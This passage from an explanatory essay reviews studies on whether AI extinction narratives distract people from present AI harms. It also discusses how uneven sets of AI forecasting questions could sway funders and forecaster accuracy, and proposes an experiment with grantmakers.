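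A narrower worry is that talk of human extinction distracts people from the harm AI is doing now. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025). Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read headlines about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about the benefits of AI, and a control group read none.

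The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The table shows how the same headlines changed their ratings of present harms. The p-values are adjusted for the number of hypotheses tested, and a low one means chance is an unlikely explanation.

| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
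|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact if they happen | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact if they happen | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only the lower impact rating in the second experiment suggests distraction, and it didn't reappear in the larger third experiment. People in every group, including the control group, thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

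This is good evidence against a simple distraction effect, at least immediately after people read a few headlines. It is weaker evidence about question sets. Participants could raise their rating of one risk without lowering any other, while a funder with a fixed budget has to choose between risks. The extinction headlines also contained a warning that AI could be catastrophic, and a forecasting question contains no such warning. If the forecast attached to the question is 1%, some readers might become less worried.

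*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point about institutions. It accepts the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but notes that they don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make well-documented present harms less visible.

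Another review, *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), found the distraction argument largely unsupported. Attention to present harms has not fallen as talk of existential risk has grown, and in some cases it has grown too. It might have grown even more without that talk, so distraction remains possible, but people who claim it still need evidence.

### How forecasts could reach funders and policymakers

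A question set could influence decisions even if the public never sees it. Alexander thinks it is hard to persuade politicians with forecasts but easy to persuade two groups heavily involved in AI safety: rationalists, an online community interested in better reasoning, and effective altruists, who try to work out where money and effort do the most good. He expects that if AI could forecast AI progress well, forecasts could quickly become part of decisions about AI policy and grants.

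An uneven set could therefore matter more to a small group of funders than to the public. Suppose a foundation receives a report with seven forecasts on AI governance and three on cyberattacks. Its staff might discuss governance for longer and find a governance grant easier to justify because they have numbers to cite. Or they might notice the gap and commission more questions about cyberattacks. Experienced grantmakers also have their own views about which risks are neglected.

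Hillebrandt's pipeline shows how a ranking could narrow what people see. By the time of the paper, it had posted six of its highest-priority questions on Manifold. The paper lists their subjects as biosecurity, AI governance and AI automation, but not cybersecurity, the source of most of the listed drafts. Someone who saw only the markets wouldn't know that the pipeline had drafted questions about cyberattacks.

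Uneven sets could also affect which subjects AI forecasters are good at. After Chandak and colleagues trained a model on OpenForesight, its accuracy on questions from the Guardian rose from 21.7% to 33.3% for world news but stayed at 43.2% for sport. There were only 20 questions on world news and 37 on sport, so the difference may be partly chance. AI was not among the five subjects they list. A developer who tested a forecaster only on general news could give a regulator confident forecasts about AI risk without knowing whether those forecasts were any good.

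No published study has followed a question set to see whether it changed a grant, a law or a company's plans. No one has shown different sets to funders and compared their decisions either, though this would be fairly cheap. Researchers could randomly assign grantmakers to read a set that favours governance, a set that favours cyberattacks, a balanced set or no questions, then ask them to divide an imaginary $10 million among several AI risks. The two uneven sets would need equally good questions with similar probabilities, so that they differed only in the number of questions on each risk. If the grantmakers gave more to whichever risk had more questions, the choice of seeds and filters would matter for more than measuring forecasters.
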